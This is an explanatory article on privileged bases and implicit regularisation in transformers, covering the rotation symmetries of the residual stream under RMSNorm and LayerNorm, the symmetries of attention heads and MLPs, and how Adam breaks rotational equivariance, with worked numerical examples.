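# Implicit regularisation and preferred axes in neural network training

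## Bases, rotations and implicit regularisation

Large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that represents each piece of a text as a list of numbers, from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads from this list and adds its output back in, and the running total is called the residual stream. In theory, the stream's coordinates, meaning the positions in the list, are interchangeable, apart from some caveats about normalisation layers. One can mix the coordinates together, undo the mixing in the weights of every layer, and get a network that computes the same function. No coordinate should therefore stand out, but in trained models a few do. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) start from Tim Dettmers's observation that certain coordinates in large transformers, the outlier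 channels, hold values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights during training.

If they are right, the finished network has a property that comes from its training algorithm and that its architecture does not explain. This would be an example of implicit regularisation, in which a training procedure reaches some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even though the objective contains no explicit penalty against the others.

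### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The embedding is a table with one vector per token, and looking up a token gives the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. A series of blocks follows, each with an attention layer and then an MLP layer. Finally, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next-token prediction. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

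An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each moving information from one position in the text to another. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are shorter vectors, often of 64 or 128 coordinates. The dot product of one position's query with another's key (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) determines how much weight the first position gives the second. The softmax function turns these dot products into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

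The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. One matrix expands the stream, typically to four times as many numbers. An activation function then acts on each number individually, and a second matrix brings the result back to the width of the stream. The simplest activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Normalisation layers control the scale of the next layer's input. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d) for a vector with d coordinates. Both usually then multiply each coordinate by a learned scale factor.

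### Bases and rotations

A basis is a set of vectors that can be combined to form every vector in a space in exactly one way. The standard basis consists of the unit vectors along the coordinate axes, and a vector's entries give how much of each basis vector it contains. A rotation is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q, one whose transpose is its inverse (QᵀQ = I), and it preserves lengths and angles. Some writers use "rotation" only for orthogonal matrices with determinant 1, which excludes reflections. The wider definition suits this subject better because reflections also preserve lengths and angles.

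A two-dimensional example shows what a rotation does to a network. The stream vector x = (5, 0) lies entirely on the first axis, and a layer that reads it with weights w = (2, 1) gets 2·5 + 1·0 = 10. Rotating both with the matrix whose rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) turns the stream vector into (3, 4), which still has length 5, and the weights into (0.4, 2.2). The layer still gets 0.4·3 + 2.2·4 = 10, so nothing downstream changes, but the one large coordinate has become two moderate ones. In d dimensions, a random rotation spreads a vector so that each coordinate receives roughly 1/√d of its length, which is about 3 per cent in a stream 1,280 coordinates wide. A handful of enormous coordinates is therefore very unexpected if the axes have no special role.

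Without normalisation, the same procedure would work with any invertible matrix in place of the rotation. A normalisation layer divides by a quantity tied to the length of the vector, which a rotation preserves but a general invertible matrix changes.

With an activation function such as ReLU, rotating the output back no longer undoes a rotation of the input. Applying ReLU directly to the vector (3, −4) gives (3, 0). If the vector is first rotated with the matrix above, it becomes (5, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −4) instead. ReLU therefore acts differently along its axes than along other directions, and a set of axes with this property is called a privileged basis.

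### Three senses of "privileged"

In the ReLU example, the basis is privileged by architecture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "privileged" in this sense, to mean that some part of the design, such as an activation function, makes the basis directions special and may encourage the network to align its internal features with them. (A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a noun is plural.) The paper gives word embeddings as an example without a privileged basis. Applying a random invertible matrix to the embedding and its inverse to the weights that follow changes every coordinate but leaves the model's outputs the same. One can tell from a network's equations, before any training, whether a basis is privileged by architecture.

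An optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also privilege a basis. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, examines how optimisers treat symmetries of the loss, which are changes of the weights that leave the network's function, and so its loss, unchanged. Suppose two training runs start from weights that differ only by a rotation of this kind. If the second path is the rotated copy of the first at every step, the optimiser is equivariant, and the choice of axes makes no difference to what the network learns. Gradient descent is equivariant under these rotations, but Adam is not, because it squares gradients entry by entry and squaring does not commute with rotation. Adam is still equivariant when the rotation is a signed permutation, which only reorders the axes and flips their signs, because the squares are reordered in the same way as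 the entries and flipping a sign does not change a square.

In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) define equivariance more broadly. They rotate the whole weight space and rewrite the loss to match, whether or not the rotation is a symmetry of the original loss. If it is, the loss stays the same and the two definitions agree.

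Lastly, people call a basis privileged when measurements of the trained network show something distinctive along its axes, such as a few coordinates with very large values or single neurons that respond to single recognisable features. This does not follow from either of the other two senses. *Toy Models of Superposition* states that features need not lie along the axes of a basis privileged by the architecture, and often do not. An optimiser that depends on the axes might likewise leave no visible pattern on them. Conversely, large values on a few residual-stream coordinates show that something singled those coordinates out, but the cause could be an overlooked detail of the architecture, the optimiser or the computer's arithmetic, and telling these apart takes an experiment.

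### Many solutions with the same loss

This matters because the training data do not determine the weights. Modern networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have far more weights than training examples. Many different settings of the weights bring the training loss (the error on the training data) to the same minimum, often zero.

The surplus has two causes. One is a shortage of constraints. If a model has two weights and the data impose only the condition θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5, every point on that line has zero loss, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). These points represent different functions, which will give different outputs on new inputs. The other cause is symmetry, where different weights give the same output on every possible input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known cases. For example, two neurons in a hidden layer can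 be swapped, together with their incoming and outgoing weights. If a linear layer W₁ feeds directly into another linear layer W₂, one can also replace W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ for any invertible matrix g, since the two changes cancel.

Implicit regularisation matters for prediction because the training data do not provide enough constraints to determine the network. Many networks that fit the training data perfectly would do badly on new data, yet the ones that training finds usually do well. In *Compressive Sensing*, Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) describe theorists' hope of finding a function R of the weights such that training ends at the zero-loss solution with the smallest R. R would then act like a penalty, even though none was added to the loss. It may depend on the starting weights and the step size. They do not expect such an R to exist in every case, and the firm results so far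 concern simplified models.

The candidates for R are mostly norms, which measure the size of a vector or matrix. The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The L2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. On the line above, (1, 2) has the smallest L2 norm, about 2.24, while (0, 2.5) has the smallest L1 norm, 2.5. More generally, minimising L1 tends to give sparse solutions, with many entries at exactly zero, while minimising L2 tends to spread the weight across many entries.

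Any square matrix acts on vectors as a rotation, then a stretch along each axis, then another rotation. The singular values are the stretch factors, and rectangular matrices work similarly. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The nuclear norm is their sum, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the L2 norm of the matrix's entries. A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has Frobenius norm 5 and nuclear norm 7. One with singular values 5 and 0 has the same Frobenius norm, but its nuclear norm is 5 and its rank is 1, so a preference for small nuclear norm is roughly a preference for low rank.

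Rotating a matrix from either side doesn't change its singular values, so its rank and both norms also stay the same. Rotating a vector doesn't change its L2 norm, but it can change its L1 norm, which is 5 for the vector (5, 0) and 7 for its rotated copy (3, 4).

### Gradient descent, momentum and Adam

The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent takes repeated steps against it:

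θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Here θₜ is the vector of all weights after t steps, gₜ is the gradient at θₜ, and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates gₜ from a random batch of training examples. Theorists often study gradient flow, the smooth path the weights follow in the limit of infinitely small steps.

In the example with two weights, the gradient always points along (1, 2). Gradient descent from (0, 0) therefore follows that direction and meets the line of solutions at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest L2 norm. A different starting point can lead to a different solution. Chou and colleagues give the general rule for least-squares problems of this type, which is that gradient flow ends at the solution nearest to where it began, even though the loss has no term that favours that solution.

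Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running total of past ones:

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + gₜ, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η mₜ

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the influence of old gradients fades. A gradient from k steps ago has weight βᵏ in every coordinate. Momentum is thus a fixed weighted sum of past gradients, so rotating all the gradients rotates the sum with them. For this reason, Singh groups momentum with plain gradient descent.

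Adam keeps a second running average. Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, calls it the default optimiser for modern language models. The rule from Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, has five lines:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here gₜ is the gradient at θₜ₋₁. The first line is a form of momentum, an average of recent gradients. The second averages their squares. It works element-wise, squaring each entry of gₜ separately, so vₜ has one entry per weight. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the third and fourth lines correct this. To make the step, the last line divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of that weight's gradients and multiplies by the step size α. The constant ε prevents division by zero. Kingma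 and Ba suggest α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

On the first step, m̂ equals the gradient and v̂ equals its square, so dividing m̂ by √v̂ + ε gives about +1 or −1 for every weight whose gradient is much larger than ε in magnitude. A weight with gradient 10 and a weight with gradient 0.001 both move by almost exactly α. On later steps the ratio depends on how consistent each weight's gradients have been, but their overall scale still cancels for each weight. An optimiser is coordinate-wise if, like Adam, it rescales each weight's update by a statistic of that weight alone.

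In the two-weight example, Adam reaches a different solution from gradient descent. The second gradient entry is always twice the first, and Adam's division removes that factor of two. Ignoring ε, both weights therefore move by equal amounts from (0, 0), and if Adam settles on the line of solutions, it does so at (5/3, 5/3) instead of (1, 2). If the same problem were written in rotated coordinates, with one axis along (1, 2), the gradient would have only one non-zero entry and Adam would head for the same solution as gradient descent.

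## Which parts of a transformer have preferred axes

Adam's solution to the two-weight problem depended on the choice of coordinates. A transformer has separate sets of coordinates for the residual stream, for the queries, keys and values inside each head, for the hidden layer in each MLP, and for the vocabulary. To test whether the architecture prefers the axes of one set, one can change its coordinates with a matrix and check whether adjusting the neighbouring weights cancels the change on every input. The matrices whose effect can be cancelled form a group. If this group contains every rotation, the architecture has no preferred axes in that set. If it contains little more than permutations (reorderings of the axes), each axis has its own role. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) places components on a scale of this kind. Activation functions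 such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, allow only permutations, RMSNorm allows rotations, and linear layers allow any invertible matrix.

From here on, vectors are rows. A layer with weight matrix W turns x into xW, and a rotation R turns x into xR.

### The residual stream under RMSNorm

Without its learned scale factors, RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square. A rotation satisfies RRᵀ = I, so it preserves length, as *La RoSA* (2025) shows in one line:

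‖xR‖² = xRRᵀxᵀ = xxᵀ = ‖x‖²

The root mean square is the length divided by √d, so it stays the same too, and therefore

RMSNorm(xR) = xR / RMS(xR) = (x / RMS(x)) R = RMSNorm(x)R

Rotating a vector and then normalising it by its root mean square gives the same result as normalising first and then rotating. For example, (5, 0) has root mean square 3.54 and normalises to (1.41, 0). Rotating (5, 0) to (3, 4) leaves the root mean square unchanged, so (3, 4) normalises to (0.85, 1.13), which is (1.41, 0) after the same rotation.

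This identity makes it possible to rotate the whole stream. Let E be the embedding, with one row per token, and U the unembedding. Let W_in stand for any matrix that reads from the stream (the query, key and value matrices and the first MLP matrix), and W_out for any matrix that writes to it (the output matrix of a head and the second MLP matrix). The rotated network has the weights

E → ER, W_in → RᵀW_in, W_out → W_out R, U → RᵀU

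A token now enters the stream as xR instead of x. The normalisation layer gives RMSNorm(x)R, and the reading matrix turns this into RMSNorm(x)R RᵀW_in = RMSNorm(x)W_in, as before. Everything inside the attention or MLP layer is therefore unchanged. If the layer used to write hW_out, it now writes hW_out R, and the sum in the stream is xR + hW_out R = (x + hW_out)R. Every later layer also receives a rotated copy of its old input, and R and Rᵀ cancel again at the unembedding. Any bias or position vector that the network adds to the stream has to be rotated as well.

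*ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) writes out this rule for every matrix, following a theorem from *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking trained models. All layers must use the same rotation R, because a layer's output must be in the same coordinates as the stream it is added to. *SliceGPT* gives each block its own rotation, so it has to insert an extra matrix into the residual connection to convert between them.

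Two tests on networks agree with the algebra. Gong and colleagues randomly initialised a transformer with about a million weights and measured the largest change in its next-token probabilities under various transformations. One shared rotation in an RMSNorm network caused essentially no change, while a separate random rotation for each matrix caused a significant change. Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model of 200 million weights. Its test loss of about 3.02 rose slightly on average because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic, but the rise was much smaller than the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

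### Why normalisation leaves only rotations

Without normalisation, one could transform the stream by any invertible matrix A and put A⁻¹ into every reader without changing the network's output. Elhage and colleagues first state the freedom in this broader form. With RMSNorm in between, the reader receives xA / RMS(xA), and applying A⁻¹ gives x / RMS(xA) instead of the original x / RMS(x), which has the same direction but may differ in size.

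Suppose A doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. It maps (3, 4) to (6, 4), which is 1.44 times as long, and (4, 3) to (8, 3), which is 1.71 times as long. The next layer would have to enlarge its input by a factor of 1.44 for one token and 1.71 for the other, which a fixed weight matrix cannot do. The error disappears for every x only if A changes all lengths by the same factor, which makes A a rotation times a constant.

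The constant can be any positive number. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, points out that multiplying the input by a positive number leaves the output unchanged. In the usual "pre-norm" design, each layer normalises its own copy of the stream, and the stream continues unnormalised. Multiplying the embedding and every writing matrix by the same positive number therefore leaves the network's output unchanged, with no adjustment to the matrices that read from the stream. (This is slightly inexact in practice because implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The full symmetry group of the stream consists of the rotations and one overall scale, and neither favours an axis.

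The narrowing matters to anyone who wants to know what a network's behaviour reveals about its weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which studies how much of a model an outsider can recover, first argues with general invertible matrices. It has to switch to orthogonal ones when it includes normalisation layers, and for LayerNorm it narrows them further. *DOTResize* (2025), another compression method, does apply general invertible matrices at the residual connections. It splits each one into a rotation and a triangular matrix, passes only the rotation through RMSNorm, and moves the triangular matrix into the weights after the normalisation layer.

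### Gains, mean subtraction and BatchNorm

RMSNorm without its learned gain has no privileged basis, but most models don't use this form of normalisation.

The usual RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale factor, or gain. In matrix form, it multiplies the normalised vector by D = diag(g), the diagonal matrix of the gains g₁, …, g_d. This operation depends on the axes, because after a rotation R the network would need RᵀDR in place of D. With gains of 2 and 0.5 and the rotation from the earlier examples, RᵀDR has 1.04 and 1.46 on the diagonal and 0.72 in both other positions. This matrix mixes the two coordinates, so a list of gains cannot express it. For arbitrary gains, only the signed permutations keep RᵀDR diagonal. Adam is equivariant under the same rotations, so the gains and Adam happen to single out the same axes.

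After training, one can get rid of the gains. The matrix after the normalisation layer multiplies the result anyway, so

RMSNorm(x) diag(g) W = RMSNorm(x) (diag(g)W)

and the network can store the product M = diag(g)W as a single matrix. This is called folding the gains. *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates language models so that they can run at 4-bit precision, folds the gains before it rotates anything. The folded network computes the same function as the original and has the full rotation symmetry.

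Folding does not make the training that produced the weights symmetric. During training, g and W were separate weights with separate updates. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to M. In a folded network, one small step of gradient descent changes M by −ηG. In a network with gains, the chain rule gives a different change:

ΔMᵢⱼ ≈ −η (gᵢ² Gᵢⱼ + Wᵢⱼ Σₖ WᵢₖGᵢₖ)

Row i of M belongs to coordinate i of the stream. The first term updates a row with gain 2 four times as fast as a row with gain 1. The second term, which comes from the update of the gain itself, rescales each row separately. Even plain gradient descent therefore treats the axes differently from other directions when the network has per-channel gains. To attribute preferred axes to the optimiser, an experiment has to remove the gains before training begins. Elhage and colleagues did this by training with a single scale factor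 shared by all coordinates, and their models performed as well as models with ordinary LayerNorm.

LayerNorm also has gains, and it subtracts the mean of the coordinates. The subtraction removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), so *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as distinguishing the all-ones direction. For example, the vector (1, 1) has mean 1 and becomes (0, 0), which stays (0, 0) if it is then rotated. Rotating (1, 1) before the subtraction can give (−0.2, 1.4), which has mean 0.6 and becomes (−0.8, 0.8).

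A privileged direction is a much weaker constraint than a privileged basis, though. Without gains, LayerNorm allows every rotation that keeps the all-ones line in place, so in a stream of 1,280 coordinates, the other 1,279 dimensions can rotate freely. The all-ones direction also makes the same angle with every axis, so mean subtraction doesn't favour growth in any particular coordinate. The gains are a more plausible cause of such growth than mean subtraction.

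One can fold the mean subtraction as well. Theus and colleagues write LayerNorm as an RMSNorm between simple linear steps. In the notation used here,

LayerNorm(x) = RMSNorm(xC) diag(g) + b

where C is the matrix that subtracts the mean and b is a learned offset. The matrix C goes into the embedding and the writing matrices, so that everything they add to the stream already has mean zero. The gains go into the reading matrices and the offset into their biases. *SliceGPT* converts LayerNorm models in this way before rotating them.

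Gong and colleagues found that a rotation changes the outputs of an unconverted LayerNorm network very little, and they conclude that the difference may not matter much in practice. But their test network had random weights. The coordinates of a random vector have a mean close to zero, so the mean subtraction removes little, and gains normally all start at one. In a trained network, with unequal gains and perhaps a large mean, the same rotation could change the outputs more.

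BatchNorm, which is common in image networks and rare in language models, depends on the axes most directly. It normalises each channel (coordinate) separately, using its mean and variance across a batch of examples. Suppose one channel varies three times as much as another and the two are uncorrelated. Plotting one against the other gives an elongated cloud of examples, which BatchNorm makes equally wide in both directions. If the cloud is first rotated by 45 degrees, both channels have the same variance, so BatchNorm rescales them by the same factor and the cloud stays elongated. BatchNorm does have a symmetry, but it also applies to each channel separately. As Zhao and colleagues note, multiplying all the weights leading into a channel by a positive number doesn't change the output.

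### The two sides of the embedding

The embedding matrix E has one row per token and one column per coordinate of the stream, so the question of preferred axes has a separate answer for each side. The vocabulary side has preferred axes because each row belongs to a particular token and the network looks up one row at a time. Replacing the rows for "cat" and "Tuesday" with two mixtures of them would change what the network receives for both words. The only harmless change to these axes is to renumber the tokens, provided the tokeniser, which converts text to token numbers, uses the new numbering too. The unembedding has the same token axes, with one extra freedom that Zhao and colleagues attribute to softmax. Adding the same vector to every token's weights shifts all the scores by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

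The width side of the embedding matrix E uses the residual stream's coordinates and has no basis of its own. Rotating the whole network by R includes replacing E with ER. People who say that embeddings have no privileged basis mean the width side.

Some models tie their embeddings, using the transpose of E as the unembedding. Tying is compatible with rotation, because the rotated embedding ER has the transpose RᵀEᵀ, which is the correct unembedding for the rotated network. For a general invertible matrix A, the correct unembedding would be A⁻¹Eᵀ, but tying gives AᵀEᵀ, and the two agree only if A is a rotation. Even in a network without normalisation, tying would therefore allow only rotations of the residual stream. It also removes the freedom to choose an overall scale, since multiplying E by a constant now multiplies the scores too. If the last normalisation layer has gains, folding them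 into the unembedding breaks the tie, and the model must store two separate matrices.

Position information can give the width side a basis. The original transformer added a fixed vector to the embedding at each position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes how consecutive coordinates of this vector hold the sine and cosine of the same angle, with a different frequency for each pair. The first pair repeats about every six positions, and the last repeats only after tens of thousands. One can rotate these vectors along with the rest of a finished network. But training never adjusts them, so a network that starts training with them has particular coordinate pairs built in. Learned position vectors don't have this effect, because they are weights like any others.

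### Inside an attention head

A head's queries, keys and values have coordinates of their own, and here the freedom is larger than in the stream. If the head receives x at one position and y at another, the dot product of query and key is

(xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

Only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ affects the attention scores, and multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix A and W_K by the transpose of A⁻¹ leaves that product unchanged. The head also takes a weighted average of the vectors yW_V and multiplies it by its output matrix W_O, so only the product W_V W_O matters. Replacing W_V with W_V B and W_O with B⁻¹W_O therefore has no effect for any invertible matrix B. A and B need not be rotations, because there is no normalisation layer between the two matrices in either pair. In a head with 64 coordinates, A and B each have 64² = 4,096 free entries.

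Tran and colleagues state that these changes, together with reordering the heads, are the only ones that leave an attention layer's function intact. The theorem requires matrices of full rank and a different query-key product in every head, which almost all weights satisfy. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* that rotations still preserve the function when the layer has biases, provided the bias vectors are rotated along with the weights.

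François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, give a smaller symmetry group for queries and keys, containing only rotations. Their group is smaller because of a choice of convention. They multiply both matrices by the same S, which preserves dot products only if S is a rotation, whereas Tran and colleagues let the change to the key matrix cancel the change to the query matrix. François and Ravera also caution that LayerNorm, biases and elementwise activations reduce the symmetry of the residual stream. Under the coupled rotation, only LayerNorm does, because biases can rotate with the stream and the activation function acts on the MLP's hidden coordinates, which the rotation doesn't change.

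Because of the larger freedom inside a head, the function a network computes does not determine the angles there. Take the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the first coordinate of every key to its second turns them into (1, 1) and (0, 1), which reduces the angle between them from 90 to 45 degrees. If every query (a, b) also becomes (a − b, b), all the dot products stay the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of the stored keys according to the cosines between them. Two networks that compute the same function could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues argue that the cosines are not properties of the function, but they do not dispute that the method works. The problem does not arise in the residual stream of an RMSNorm network, because the freedom there is limited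 to rotations, which preserve angles.

Most current language models encode positions with rotary position encoding (RoPE), and this removes nearly all of the freedom between queries and keys. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns every pair through an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. For tokens m − n positions apart, the dot product becomes

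x W_Q R₍ₘ₋ₙ₎ W_Kᵀ yᵀ

where R₍ₘ₋ₙ₎ is the combined turn. A matrix A and its inverse now have R₍ₘ₋ₙ₎ between them and cancel only if A commutes with it at every distance. Tran and colleagues prove that A can then do no more than rotate and rescale each pair separately. This takes two numbers per pair, or 64 in a head with 64 coordinates, where there were 4,096 before. RoPE therefore gives the queries and keys preferred planes, although no axis within a plane is special. The values and the output matrix keep their full freedom because RoPE does not act on them.

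Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. All the heads in a group must then change coordinates together. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the free parameters between queries and keys in a layer with H heads of D coordinates. There are H·D² in a basic transformer, and G·D with RoPE and G groups. For 32 heads, 8 groups and 128 coordinates per head, the count falls from 524,288 to 1,024. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for coordinates that make a model easier to store at low precision, leaves the query-key rotations alone because so few remain, and uses the value-output rotations instead.

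The algebra of the value-output pair also applies to LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning a large model by training relatively few parameters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA to it, where B has a small number of columns, say 16, and A has as many rows. For any invertible 16 × 16 matrix g, replacing B with Bg⁻¹ and A with gA leaves the correction unchanged. The adapter's 16 inner coordinates therefore have no preferred axes, and each adapted matrix has 256 redundant degrees of freedom.

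### The hidden layer of the MLP

In the earlier ReLU example, (3, −4) became (3, 0), while its rotated copy (5, 0) stayed as it was. In an MLP, this difference reaches the output. If the second matrix adds the two hidden values with weights (1, 1), the original output is 3. Applying the same rotation to the output weights gives (−0.2, 1.4), and the output becomes 5 × (−0.2) = −1.

Some inputs give the same output in both versions. Hidden values of (4, 3) give an output of 7. After the rotation they become (0, 5), and the output is still 5 × 1.4 = 7. ReLU changes nothing in either version because no value is negative, and without ReLU the rotation cancels out. But the rotation is not a symmetry, because a symmetry must preserve the output for every input, and the rotation changes it for (3, −4).

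Swapping whole neurons still leaves the output unchanged, and with ReLU one can also double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. In the first example, this changes the hidden values to (6, −4) and the output weights to (0.5, 1), and the output is still 3. The scaling factor must be positive, because flipping the sign of the first neuron would give (−3, −4), and ReLU would turn both values into zero. Tanh allows sign flips but no other rescaling, and GELU allows neither. Many recent models have a gated MLP, which multiplies the activated values by a second set of hidden values that has no activation function. Each value in that second set can be scaled by any nonzero factor, including a negative one, if the outgoing weights compensate, but the neurons still cannot be mixed with one another.

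*GaugeQuant* has the same limit. One can rotate the hidden values after the activation function and undo the rotation in the second matrix, but one cannot merge the rotation into the first matrix, so the model would have to compute it every time it runs.

For ReLU networks, the list of symmetries is complete only for typical weights. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a neuron that computes ReLU(ax + b). When a = 0, the neuron outputs zero whether b is 0 or −1, although no rescaling turns one setting into the other. Such cases allow extra weight changes that preserve the output at particular weights, but they do not make rotation a symmetry of the hidden layer in general.

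### The components compared

The table gives the group for each set of coordinates, assuming typical weights and compensating changes in the neighbouring matrices.

| Coordinates | Changes that leave the function intact | What the architecture singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm without gains | All rotations, the same one in every layer; one overall scale if embeddings are untied | Nothing |
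| Residual stream, RMSNorm with gains | Signed permutations; all rotations after folding | The axes, until folding |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm without gains | Rotations that keep the all-ones line in place; all rotations after folding | One direction, which is not an axis |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm with gains | Permutations, and flipping all signs together; all rotations after folding | The axes and the all-ones direction, until folding |
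| Channels under BatchNorm | Signed permutations; a positive scale for each channel's incoming weights | The axes |
| Embedding, vocabulary side | Renumbering the tokens | One axis per token |
| Embedding, width side | The same as the residual stream | Nothing of its own, except with fixed sinusoidal positions |
| Queries and keys, without RoPE | Any invertible matrix | Nothing |
| Queries and keys, with RoPE | A rotation and a scale within each pair of coordinates | Planes, but no axes within them |
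| Values and head output | Any invertible matrix | Nothing |
| Inner coordinates of a LoRA adapter | Any invertible matrix | Nothing |
| MLP hidden layer, ReLU | Permutations and positive scales | The axes |
| MLP hidden layer, tanh | Signed permutations | The axes |
| MLP hidden layer, GELU | Permutations | The axes |

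## Theory: what gradient descent selects when the loss has symmetries

A continuous symmetry of the loss, meaning one that can be applied by an arbitrarily small amount, restricts the path that gradient descent takes. Rotations and rescalings are continuous. The argument below doesn't apply to swapping two neurons, because a swap can't be made arbitrarily small.

### The gradient is perpendicular to a symmetry

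Let T_s be a change of the weights by an amount s, where T₀ leaves them alone and L(T_s(θ)) = L(θ) for every s. Let ξ(θ) be the direction in which θ starts to move as s increases from zero. The loss is constant along this path, so its derivative is zero, and the chain rule gives

⟨∇L(θ), ξ(θ)⟩ = 0

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The gradient is perpendicular to the symmetry direction for the same reason that the steepest way up a hill crosses the contour lines at right angles. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove the converse as well: if the gradient is perpendicular to ξ at every setting of the weights, the change is a symmetry.

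Gradient flow moves the weights with velocity −∇L, so it never moves along ξ. In physics, Noether's theorem derives a conserved quantity, such as energy, from every continuous symmetry, and one might expect the same here. But gradient flow conserves something only if ξ is itself the gradient of a function h. In that case

dh/dt = ⟨∇h, dθ/dt⟩ = −⟨ξ, ∇L⟩ = 0

For a linear symmetry, ξ(θ) = θA for some fixed matrix A. This is the gradient of a function exactly when A is symmetric, and the function is then h(θ) = ½θAθᵀ. Stretching the weights gives a symmetric A, but rotating them gives an antisymmetric one (Aᵀ = −A), for which the formula for h is zero at every θ. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) notes this limitation of its method for deriving conserved quantities.

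### Rescaling and the effective learning rate

Rescaling the weights leading into a BatchNorm channel does not change the output, nor does rescaling the embedding and all the matrices that write to the residual stream of an untied pre-norm transformer together. If w is the vector of all the weights in either set, the symmetry direction is w, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. Since w is also the gradient of ½‖w‖², gradient flow conserves the norm. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) describes the flow as confined to a sphere.

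Actual training takes finite steps, and each step leaves the sphere along a tangent. With g for the gradient, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

so the norm grows at every step. This growth slows learning down. Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to w shows that ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c, which means that longer weight vectors have smaller gradients. Let γ be the size of the gradient at the vector of length one that points the same way as w. Then ‖g‖ = γ/‖w‖. The function depends only on the direction of w, and one step turns this direction by an angle of about

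η‖g‖/‖w‖ = (η/‖w‖²) γ

The ratio η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate. If η = 0.1 and γ = 1, a step turns a vector of length 1 by 5.7 degrees and a vector of length 10 by 0.057 degrees.

Suppose γ stays roughly constant, as it may when the randomness of the batches keeps the gradient from vanishing. Each step then adds η²γ²/‖w‖² to the squared norm. After a large number of steps t, the squared norm is about ηγ√(2t), and the effective learning rate is about 1/(γ√(2t)), which does not depend on the chosen learning rate η. A run with a larger η produces longer weights, but their direction eventually changes no faster.

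Weight decay changes this. It multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is a small constant, and so removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² from the squared norm. The norm settles where the loss and the gain are equal:

2ηλ‖w‖² = η²γ²/‖w‖², so ‖w‖² = γ√(η/(2λ))

At this equilibrium, each step rotates the weights by √(2ηλ) radians, regardless of the gradient's size or the starting norm. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 0.01 radians, or 0.57 degrees. After a disturbance, the norm takes roughly 1/(4ηλ) = 5,000 steps to return to equilibrium.

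When shrinking a weight vector w doesn't change the network's function, weight decay affects the result only through how fast the direction of w keeps changing. The usual description of weight decay as a penalty on complexity doesn't apply to such weights.

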